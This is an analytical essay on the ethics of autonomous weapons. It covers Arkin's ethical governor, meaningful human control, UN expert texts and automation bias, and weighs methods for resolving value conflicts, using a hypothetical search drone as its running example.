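The best-known attempt to program these rules is the ethical governor, which Arkin developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. In 2007 he proposed a larger architecture, whose abstract appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). One part would block unethical actions before the robot took them, and another would build ethical limits into its behaviour from the start. A third would make the robot adapt after a wrongful act, using a function modelled on guilt. A fourth would advise operators of their responsibility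 for deploying it.

The governor is the part that blocks actions. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. By 2009 he and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had a prototype running in a simulator. Before a simulated drone could fire, the governor ran through four steps:

1. It compared the drone's certainty about the target with a minimum set before the mission.
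2. It checked a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, any one of which could block the attack.
3. It checked whether the rules of engagement obliged the drone to attack. Without such an obligation, the drone held its fire.
4. It searched through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm, and compared that harm with a permitted maximum.

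The governor took the maximum permitted collateral damage from a table with five levels of military necessity. It permitted none at the lowest level, "low" damage at the second, "medium" at the third and fourth, and "high" at the fifth. The researchers called these values purely hypothetical.

In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and permitted the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

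These demonstrations showed that software can apply explicit rules to facts it already has, but not that a drone could obtain those facts. The researchers described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their work, so they did not address the base-rate problem. The judgement about the taxi came from the table. Its creators had decided in advance how much harm each level of necessity would justify, and at the highest level they permitted every category of harm.

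The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished the "easy" proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that will cause the least harm from the "hard" one of deciding whether an attack is worth any harm at all. The governor's search is a serious attempt at the easy problem, but it has only the hypothetical table for the hard one.

Arkin has replied to this kind of criticism by saying he expects target recognition to become good enough eventually. He would also confine such weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, where fewer moral questions would arise. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is a fair answer for hospitals and cemeteries, which a programmer can list, but it does not help with the taxi, because no explicit rule sets the value of a convoy.

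Arkin also planned for soldiers who override the governor. He told the science writer Hyman that the system would alert military lawyers, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He said he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon on the finished project, and he has since adapted the governor for health care.

### Newer attempts

Researchers have recently tried other ways to put proportionality into software. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a simulated operator and AI had an hour to plan how to disable an air defence network without explosives, and had to weigh this against cutting off civilians' internet connections. They reached a lawful balance at first, but it broke down when uncertainty was high. This was partly because of the model, which based military advantage in part on the authority delegated to the AI. The advantage score fell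 below zero while the expected harm stayed high. Legally, military advantage does not depend on how much authority a machine has, so the simulation is weak evidence about real attacks.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the law of war. One question concerns a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly by restating the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

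*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to testing behaviour, because it measures how often models choose civilian or dual-use targets in simulated military decisions. It also warns that describing machines as applying legal rules is "technically false". The warning also applies to the governor, which matched symbols such as "cultural landmark" against a list that people had written.

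A more modest design than Arkin's would only block attacks outside an approved mission plan, leaving distinction and proportionality to the commander. Engineers could probably build this, since the plan's area, time limit and target types can be specified exactly, but the commander would still need a defensible way to choose these limits.

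## Specifying human control

The search drone fires without waiting for anyone's approval, so its designers have to decide what part people should play in its attacks. Diplomats usually discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into use in 2013. The phrase means enough human involvement for the use of force to reflect human judgement and for people to answer for it.

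Almost everyone in the debate accepts some version of this norm. Even Russia, which sees no need for new rules on autonomous weapons, has called human control important for complying with the law of war, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. Most of the disagreement is about what forms this control should take, which Russia said each state should decide for itself.

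### Why people with different values agree on control

People who care most about civilian lives want human control so that an operator can stop a drone from firing at a bus that its software has mistaken for an army truck. Campaigners for accountability want someone who can explain an attack. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva experts that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Those who argue from dignity, as Heyns did, want a human being to have the chance to judge whether a death is necessary.

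These purposes call for different kinds of control. An operator with a veto during the flight can save lives without knowing why the commander ordered the mission. Accountability may require only that the commander knew what she was launching, even if nobody could stop it afterwards. Dignity in Heyns's sense requires deliberation before anyone dies, and an operator who glances at a screen and does nothing has not deliberated. A design team that writes "human control" in its hierarchy should therefore record which value that control is meant to serve.

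Human control is probably not a value in itself. A war criminal has complete control over his rifle, and that doesn't make his killings any better. Control is a means of protecting life, and a design team that cared only about protecting life should remove the abort button if tests showed that operators mostly made things worse by using it. Many people would still want to keep the button, probably because they think that leaving the decision to a machine wrongs the victim. On that view, control is also part of respecting the victim, much as listening is part of a respectful conversation. Control then belongs among the norms in the values hierarchy, under several values at once.

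### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition of meaningful human control comes from a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio (a co-author of the convoy study) and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and they have made that process their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

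The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people in the circumstances. To test this, engineers can change the circumstances and see whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. If the search drone fires at an army truck, they can check whether it would have held fire had the crew climbed out with their hands up, or had a school bus been passing. A drone that would have fired in both cases fails the condition, however well it recognises trucks.

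The **tracing** condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who knows, or is in a position to know, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The condition is not met by an engineer who knows the software perfectly but thinks only the army should take the blame, or by a commander who accepts the blame but knows only what the drone's marketing material says about it.

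On this account, having a person fire each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An operator who approves every shot without understanding what the software can get wrong does not satisfy the tracing condition. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically might satisfy both conditions, if its crew understand it and switch it on only where there is nothing else to hit.

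The definition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. The commander has a reason to destroy a rocket launcher, and the family living next to it has a reason to want the drone gone. The drone cannot track both, so the team has to return to its moral framework, such as the law of war, to decide which should prevail. Tracking is also a matter of degree. No drone will respond to everything that might move a decent soldier, such as the pity that led Stigler to spare a crippled bomber. No autonomous weapon can meet a condition that requires this, so anyone who proposes a weaker condition has to specify how responsive the weapon must be.

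In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the two conditions to give engineers something closer to a specification. Their examples were self-driving cars and hiring software, but the properties can also be applied to the search drone.

1. **An explicit moral domain.** The designers define the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system keeps within them. The drone might be limited to open country that civilians have left.
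2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** People and machine need to represent the task, and each other's abilities, in ways that fit together. The commander has to know, for instance, that the drone cannot tell a wounded soldier from a healthy one.
3. **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** If the army would blame the operator for a wrongful attack, she must be able to stop it and have permission to do so.
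4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** Each action of the machine is connected to the action of a person who is aware of her moral responsibility, such as the commander who entered the target types.

The first property makes tracking much more practical. Nobody knows how to build a drone that responds to every reason for holding fire, but a commander can keep a fairly unresponsive drone away from places where such reasons are likely to arise. This means the army can use the drone in fewer places.

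### Requirements for the weapon, the operator and the chain of command

Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, an account of an earlier UN discussion, reports that the technology analyst Marcel Dickow distinguishes control by design (technical features such as the interface) from control in use (procedures). The search drone needs both kinds of control.

Limits on the weapon come first because they determine what the commander can know when she launches it. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) distinguishes weapons for which a commander sets where and when force will occur from weapons that apply force to a "what", a pattern in the sensor data that represents a type of target. An officer who shells a crossroads at noon knows the place and the time, while the drone's commander has specified only kinds of vehicle. Limits on area and duration restore some of her knowledge of where and when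 the drone will use force.

How much they give back depends on traffic. A square of 20 square kilometres is about 4.5 kilometres across, so a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in four and a half minutes. What the commander saw on the roads before launch will be out of date for most of an hour-long flight. Shrinking the square does not solve this, because cars cross a smaller square in less time. The team could require the drone to lock itself again after ten minutes unless someone confirms that conditions have not changed, or allow hour-long flights only where the army has closed the roads.

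*Rolling text*, the working draft by the experts of the GGE on LAWS (December 2025), lists target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of attacks among the things states should limit. It also says a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The search drone complies because its software stops learning before testing begins.

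An operator who supervises the drone needs information, time and a means to intervene. Suppose an image takes one second to reach her, she needs eight seconds to notice the alert, recognise a bus and press the button, and the abort command takes another second to travel back. The drone must wait at least ten seconds between announcing a target and firing. If she supervises five drones and they all announce targets at once, she may need 40 seconds to look at them all, so the last would have to wait 42 seconds. These figures are invented, and testers would have to measure the real ones with tired operators at night. Without such a calculation, designers cannot tell whether an operator is able to intervene. The specification should also limit how many weapons one person supervises, since Cummings found that naval personnel did worse with 16 missiles than with fewer.

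The remaining requirements concern the chain of command. The December draft calls for a human assessment of the legal obligations, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and internal procedures for investigating incidents. The ministry could require commanders to pass an examination on the drone's known failures before unlocking it. It could also forbid superiors from punishing an operator for aborting an attack in good faith.

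### The Red Cross, the Pentagon and the expert group

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. All other autonomous weapons would be limited to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Since 2021, the ICRC has also recommended requiring effective human supervision, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and restricting the situations in which these weapons are used, for example to those where no civilians are present.

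The search drone could satisfy the rule on targets if its list contained only tanks, rocket launchers and other purpose-built military vehicles. The ICRC's proposal would probably rule out using it on roads shared with farmers and delivery drivers. But it would let the drone kill the crew of a tank on an empty plain without a human choosing that tank. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's plea, reported in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that states never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

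American policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, whose latest known version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon does not require manual control of it. The directive also contains requirements that an engineer could build to. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them the system's status.

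Under the directive, autonomous weapons may skip a special review by senior officials if they are limited, roughly, to self-defence or non-lethal force. People often misread these exemptions as the only uses the directive allows. The search drone attacks vehicles instead of defending a base, so it would need this review before development and again before fielding. If it passed, commanders could use it on a busy road as long as they obeyed the law of war. A drone that hunts people could be approved in the same way.

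The expert group's text of September 2026 concerns what states should do and is not binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system under this text. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon that picks its targets from a class falls within the definition. A weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, is treated differently. On the chair's reading, then, sending the drone after "any rocket launcher in this area" differs from sending it after six launchers that the commander has already found. This is close to the moral distinction between someone who programs a category in advance and someone who knows whom she is attacking.

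The text requires states to keep enough control and human judgement over such weapons to comply with the law. This requirement became vaguer with each round of talks. The December draft required states to restrict the weapons to military objects and to a defined perimeter. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature, and it contained no specific ban on targeting people. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the United States, Russia and others insisted on further cuts in the final session, and the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. The chair said afterwards that it must still be possible to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the purpose of the reference to predictability.

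| | Red Cross proposals | US directive (2023) | Expert text (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must keep | Control over the use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Control and human judgement sufficient for compliance with the law |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Possible after senior review | No specific ban in the July draft |
| Objects they may attack | Military objectives by nature | Any lawful target | Restriction to military objectives by nature gone by July |
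| The search drone on a road that civilians use | Probably forbidden | Allowed after review and testing, within the law | Allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited as the law requires |

Ethics fared worse than control. Under the December draft, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when operating these weapons, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits the phrase. The December draft did not mention dignity. Its nearest equivalent was a restatement of the Martens clause, which remains in the preamble of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons regardless of what the experts write. Diplomats can therefore still appeal to the clause when arguing from dignity, though it is uncertain what the clause achieves.

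The experts have therefore treated human control as a means of obeying the law, and the law of war does not require anyone to consider each enemy soldier's life before killing him. If a machine could one day comply with the law better on its own, their wording would seem to let its users reduce human control accordingly. The norm does not reflect the view that human control also serves dignity.

### How much a human in the loop adds

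Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot fire without her approval, and "on the loop" if it fires unless she stops it. Either arrangement protects people only if she sometimes correctly disagrees with the machine. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean both accepting a computer's advice too readily, which is the tendency that worried Cummings, and overlooking a problem because the computer did not report it.

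In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97 per cent. When the computer told students to do something that the gauges showed to be wrong, they did it about 65 per cent of the time. Students in a simulation do not have lives at stake as soldiers do, but professional pilots have also made these mistakes in similar experiments.

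Training may help operators, but a one-day course might make them more likely to rely on AI too much. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

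During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had been trained to trust the software. The crews had been able to intervene, but they had no good reason to doubt the screen and not enough time to look for one.

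Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a human contributes. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of a vehicle and *X* the operator's decision to attack it or not. Their measure is

Responsibility = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Roughly, the formula gives the share of the unpredictability in the operator's decisions that remains once one knows what the machine recommended. It is 0 if she always follows the machine and 1 if her decisions have nothing to do with its recommendations.

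Suppose the ministry changes the search drone so that an operator must approve each attack. Out of every 100 vehicles, the software classes 20 as targets. The operator approves 19 of these, vetoes one and attacks none of the other 80. The three outcomes have probabilities of 0.19, 0.01 and 0.80, which gives *H*(*X*,*Y*) = 0.779, *H*(*Y*) = 0.722 and *H*(*X*) = 0.701. The operator's share is (0.779 − 0.722) / 0.701, or about 8 per cent, although the drone cannot fire without her. If she vetoed eight of the 20, her share would be about 37 per cent.

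Douer and Meyer also modelled a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good, because a rational person relies on the more accurate judgement. Her share rises again if she weighs mistakes very differently from the designers, since she then has reason to disregard a machine built around their priorities. In the model, it makes no difference whether she is in the loop or on it, because she has the same information in both cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

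That conclusion goes further than the measure supports. The operator in the example scores 8 per cent whether she vetoes one vehicle in 20 at random or always vetoes the one in 20 that is full of children. She would score 100 per cent by ignoring the software and tossing a coin. A low share therefore shows that the operator rarely overrides the software, but not whether her vetoes matter.

A high share of human control is not always good either. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

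The model also leaves out time pressure, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that it assumes stable conditions and ideal operators. It is most useful for showing designers where a human contribution can come from. An operator who sees only the image the software has already labelled has little basis for disagreeing with the label. She could contribute more with a separate source of information, such as a second camera that the software does not use or an observer who can see the road. Requiring an independent source would protect the people on the road better than requiring an approval button.

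### Speed and lost communications

Armed forces object that human control can lose battles, and The Cipher Brief sets out their reasons. A radio link delays commands, and an enemy can jam it or feed it false signals, so aircraft in contested airspace need some autonomy to remain useful. Machines also shorten the time it takes to respond to an attack.

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, where it has largely prevailed. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer, 2016) accepts that systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships react when there is no time for a human decision. But it argues that these weapons are fixed to a ship or a trailer, fire at objects and operate within tightly set limits, and that they are not what mainly worries critics of autonomous weapons. The search drone may spend an hour looking for a truck, so a ten-second delay before it fires will seldom matter. The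 delay could matter if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire, but that is a reason to try giving the operator a faster interface before considering removing her.

Lost communications are a harder problem. The drone currently aborts whenever it loses its link, so an enemy who can jam the link can protect every vehicle in the area. The team could control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do with some of theirs. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range. Both sides have also used drones whose software steers the last stretch to a target that the pilot has already chosen. Similarly, a search drone that lost contact could finish an attack that an operator had already approved, but not start a new one.

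Some governments want to let a weapon keep choosing targets by itself after launch, on the grounds that a commander has exercised control by setting its limits beforehand. The chair of the expert group asked states about this, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. Turkey answered in September 2026 that control need not be constant or direct, and that the agreed text does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised.

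Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows in principle for a drone to continue after its link fails, since neither tracking nor tracing requires a live radio link. Whether this is defensible depends on how well the limits on the drone prevent the mistakes an operator would have caught. In a stretch of sea with only warships in it, they may prevent nearly all of them. On a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian, even an accurate drone may select mostly civilian vehicles, and an operator with a working link is the last chance to catch those mistakes. If the commander lets the drone continue there after enemy jamming cuts the link, civilian drivers lose that protection.

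## Settling conflicts between values

Letting the search drone keep operating after the enemy jams its link could save soldiers from a rocket launcher's fire, but it also endangers the drivers on the road. This is a value conflict, meaning that at least two values favour different options and none of them is so important that the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of another.

### Conflicts that weapons designers face

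Soldiers' safety often conflicts with civilians' safety. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots at first stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. On 14 April some of them mistook refugees' vehicles near Djakovica for a military convoy and killed about 70 people. Flying lower might have given them a better view but would have exposed them to that fire. The search drone can fly low because nobody is on board, but its designers face the same conflict when they set the threshold for identifying a target.

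Philosophers disagree about how to settle this conflict. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state's duty to its own soldiers outranks its duty to foreign civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around the enemy's civilians as they would around their own. Whoever sets the drone's threshold takes a position in this dispute, even if they don't realize it.

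Speed conflicts with deliberation, since the ten-second delay that lets an operator recognise a bus also gives a launcher's crew ten seconds to fire. Secrecy conflicts with accountability, because the images that show an investigator why the drone fired may also show the enemy how to fool its cameras. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2011) lists accountability and confidentiality among the pairs of requirements that civilian engineers, too, struggle to combine.

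### Scoring three versions of the drone

Suppose the ministry can choose between three versions of the search drone. In the first, an operator must approve each attack. In the second, the drone attacks unless the operator vetoes it. In the third, nobody can intervene after activation. The team scores each version out of 10 on three values, for use on a road shared with civilians. It then multiplies each score by a weight for that value's importance and adds up the results. The numbers are invented.

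| Version | Civilian protection | Protection of own forces | Accountability | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | 8 | 3 | 9 | **7.3** | 5.7 |
| Human veto | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| No human after activation | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5.2 | **6.6** |

With the first set of weights, approval scores highest, at 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.3. The second set gives the most weight to the army's own forces, and the version without a human wins by 0.1 points. If all three values count equally, approval and veto tie. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the weights, and surveys of how people rank values cannot show which weights are right.

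Weights also imply an exchange rate between lives. If one point on either of the first two scales stands for ten lives a year, one civilian's life is worth two and a half soldiers' lives under the first set of weights, and one soldier's life is worth about 1.7 civilians' lives under the second. A team that uses either set adopts its exchange rate, even though few ministries would publish it.

Weighted scoring also assumes that the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the team's ranking of the three versions on civilian protection but thinks the differences are larger, and scores them 9, 7 and 2 instead of 8, 7 and 5. With the second set of weights, the totals become 6.0, 6.5 and 5.7, so the veto wins even though the ranking on civilian protection and the weights are the same.

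Some disputes that appear to be about weights are about facts. Approval scores 8 for civilian protection only if operators catch the machine's mistakes. If tests showed that tired operators approved nearly everything, the team might lower that score to 6. With the first set of weights, approval would then drop to 6.3, below the veto. The scores also depend on where the weapon is used. At sea, the version without a human might protect civilians as well as the others. It makes sense to test the scores before arguing about the weights.

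### Priorities, minimums and what they assume

A team that distrusts these numbers could try to use only the rankings of the versions on each value. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to how well voters' rankings can be combined, and in 2005 Maarten Franssen argued that the proof also applies to design criteria. With three or more options, no general method can combine every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions: an option that ranks above another on every value must also rank above it overall, the order of two options must not depend on a third, and no single value may determine the overall ranking regardless of the others. A particular case may still have an obvious answer, but any general rule has to use more information than the rankings or give up one of the conditions.

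Strict priority gives up the last condition because one value dictates the choice. The team ranks the values, picks the version that does best on the first, and looks at the second only to break a tie. If civilian protection comes first, approval wins with 8 points. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but using it means assuming that no gain in soldiers' safety could justify even the slightest loss in civilian protection. If approval scored 7.01 and the veto 7, the team would still have to choose approval, however many more soldiers died as a result. Ties are also rare, so the second and third values would seldom affect the choice.

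With minimum thresholds, the team decides how much of each value a version must have and rejects any version that falls short. With the second set of weights, the version without a human had the highest total, but it scores only 3 for accountability. A minimum of 5 for accountability would rule it out, leaving the veto version with the highest total, 6.5 against 5.7 for the approval version. If the minimum is 5 for all three values, only the veto version passes, whatever the weights.

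This rule is less demanding than weighted scoring because the team doesn't have to say how many points of one value make up for the loss of a point of another, but the team still has to defend each minimum. Choosing a minimum after the scores are known can be a way to pick the winner, so the team should take its minimums from outside the project, for instance from the law of war or an existing safety standard. Minimums can also produce odd results when a score falls just short. If the minimum were 5, a version that scored 4.9 for accountability and 10 for everything else would lose to one that scored 5 throughout.

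Another option is to pick the version whose lowest score is highest. This again favours the veto, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 3 for each of the other two. The rule protects against a disastrous failure on any one value, but it assumes that a score of 3 for accountability is as bad as a score of 3 for soldiers' safety, which is hard to establish.

In slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, Van de Poel gives each approach a motto. The motto for calculation is "only the best", and for thresholds it is "good enough". The other two approaches, with the mottos "try harder" and "think again", change the choice itself rather than the method of choosing.

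### Moral overload and redesign

If the team sets a minimum of 7 for every value, none of the three versions passes. The economist Timur Kuran called this situation moral overload in 1998. A person has a minimum for each of her values, and the feasible options that meet all the minimums make up what Kuran called her moral opportunity set. When that set is empty, she cannot act without violating at least one of her values.

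Kuran described several ways people cope with conflicts between values. They may lower a minimum for the occasion and make up for it later, persuade themselves that there was no conflict, avoid the choice, keep different values for different parts of life, or revise their values. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected that revising a moral code just to escape dilemmas nearly always makes it less demanding. His objection would apply to a ministry that dropped its minimum for accountability because no drone could meet it.

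Van den Hoven and colleagues also propose making new options feasible, a strategy they think Kuran overlooked. They start from the "moral residue", the duty that remains unfulfilled even after someone has chosen as well as she could. If the army justifiably fires at a launcher and kills a passing farmer, it still owes his family something. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that such cases give us a further duty to arrange our lives so that, when we ought to do two things, we can do both. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that engineers share this duty and can sometimes fulfil it by inventing something.

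Their everyday example is the baby monitor, which lets parents go to a party next door while looking after their child. A larger one comes from Dutch flood defence. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary, which would have destroyed its tidal wildlife. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close during storms. The barrier, which opened in 1986, was still a compromise, but it served both values far better than choosing one of them would have.

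Redesign could help the search drone in the same way. Human approval scores only 3 for protecting the army's own forces because jamming stops the attack. If engineers added a relay aircraft that resists jamming, that score would rise to 6, and the veto's would rise from 6 to 7. Approval would then win with both sets of weights, with 7.9 and 7.2 points against 7.0 for the veto each time. People who disagree about the relative worth of soldiers and civilians could then agree on a drone. Someone who cared almost exclusively about soldiers would still prefer the version without a human, which scores 9 for protecting them.

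Redesign is best done early. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* observes that moral conflicts often result from recent bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets that left governments with terrible choices once the virus arrived. Similarly, a ministry that saves money on a drone's radio link may later tell the public that it must choose between dead soldiers and an unsupervised drone. Even if that is true by then, it is only true because the ministry bought the inadequate link.

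Van den Hoven and colleagues give precision weapons as their military example. In theory, a more accurate bomb lets an army destroy a dangerous target without killing the people nearby. They add that this only shows the logic of military thinking, and that someone has to establish independently whether the technology works as promised. They also warn of the "technological fix", a technical solution to a problem that is really social. Growing more grain does not end hunger if the poor cannot afford it, and a more accurate drone does not help civilians whose government has decided to attack them.

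New technology can create conflicts as well. Van den Hoven and colleagues mention nuclear power, which cuts greenhouse gases but leaves waste for future generations. The relay aircraft might lead commanders to send drones into towns they previously left alone. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* also notes that innovation helps only where values conflict because of the limits of current technology. For example, no invention can satisfy both accountability and secrecy if accountability means publishing every image and secrecy means publishing none.

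### Judgement without a formula

The team can still ask whether it has understood the two values correctly. When governments banned the coolants that were destroying the ozone layer, refrigerator makers at first rejected the flammable substitutes because they defined safety as using a coolant that does not burn. An East German manufacturer, encouraged by Greenpeace, built a refrigerator with a flammable coolant anyway. Inspectors approved it because the risk of an explosion, which was the danger people wanted to avoid, was low.

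Secrecy and accountability may allow a similar solution. The independent investigator who receives the drone's record could have security clearance, so the army would not have to publish the images. On the day of the attack, the army could publish a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the images but would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The investigator could then check that the record was genuine. Families would still lose something compared with full publication, because they would have to trust the investigator.

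The danger is that a team redefines a value until the conflict disappears. If it decided that accountability meant only an internal report to the commander, the conflict with secrecy would be gone, but the commander would also escape outside scrutiny. A fair test is whether the people whom the value protects would recognise the new definition. A refrigerator's owner would accept "doesn't explode" as a definition of safety, because it gives her all the protection she expected, but a family that gets no answers would not accept an internal report as accountability.

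Judgement does not always identify a better option. The version that requires approval protects civilians better and the version with a veto protects soldiers better, and a careful panel might find neither better overall. That would not necessarily make them equal. If they were equal, adding a slightly better camera to one should make it the better choice, but usually it would not. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". She thinks that when reasons do not decide between options, people may rationally choose by committing to one, much as someone commits to a career. A country might commit to never letting a weapon fire without approval, as part of what it stands for.

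Chang's idea is attractive when the people who make the commitment also live with the results. With military AI, many of the people at risk are foreign civilians, who have no say in what another country stands for. The idea therefore works better for choosing between two versions that both treat those civilians acceptably than for deciding how much danger to put them in.

A more ordinary weakness of judgement is that two sensible panels may reach different conclusions, and neither can prove the other wrong. Weighted scoring only hides this disagreement, since the panels would have chosen different weights. Van de Poel recommends combining the methods. A team should first reject designs that fall below minimums expressing moral obligations, then look for better designs, and make trade-offs only among those that remain. If no design meets the minimums, the team should consider not building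 the product. For a weapon this order seems best, because it prevents a high score for soldiers' safety from outweighing a basic duty to civilians.

### Whether dignity and life can be weighed

None of the three scores covers dignity. The team could add a fourth column and give the version without a human 1 point for dignity, but weighted scoring would then let that version recover the lost points by protecting more soldiers. Anyone who thinks, as Heyns did, that a machine should never have the power to kill people cannot accept this, however heavily the team weights dignity. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common unit. People who share Heyns's view make a stronger claim, that no amount of protection for soldiers can make up for a loss of dignity.

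The philosopher Joseph Raz gave friendship as an example of this stronger kind. Someone who would name a price for betraying a friend, however high, has misunderstood friendship. Defenders of absolute limits make the same argument about dignity. They say that asking how many soldiers' lives would justify letting a machine choose its victims already treats the victims as things that can be traded. The law contains limits of this kind, such as the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptional circumstances, including war, to justify torture.

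Another argument for such limits is practical. Armies under pressure tend to decide that the present emergency justifies an exception, and they can easily adjust a number in a spreadsheet. A rule without exceptions is harder to weaken, and outsiders can more easily see when someone breaks it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that refusing to weigh lives does not stop people from dying. If banning a certain weapon leads to a hundred more deaths, the loss is the same as if someone had weighed those lives and chosen to sacrifice them. Governments already weigh small risks of death when they decide which roads to improve. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about 13 million dollars. Without such a figure, it would have to either spend its entire budget on one junction or choose between junctions with no basis for comparing them.

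Uncertainty makes absolute limits harder to apply. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked in 2006 what someone who considers it absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person should do when there is a small chance that a target is innocent. If any chance is too much, nobody may ever use a weapon. If a chance below 1 per cent is acceptable, an army could carry out hundreds of individually permissible attacks and almost certainly kill an innocent person in at least one of them.

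Some philosophers compromise by saying that a limit holds until respecting it would be catastrophic. This matches what many people think about torture and about shooting down hijacked airliners, but someone must then decide how many deaths amount to a catastrophe, which again requires weighing the limit against lives.

The consequentialist seems right about the risk to life. Setting the drone's target threshold already means trading some lives against others, even if no one weighs them openly. But the comparison with roads is limited, because people who accept the risks of a road also get to drive on it, while a farmer under the search drone bears a risk for the benefit of an army that may be his enemy. That is a good reason to set a firm minimum for civilian protection before any weighing starts.

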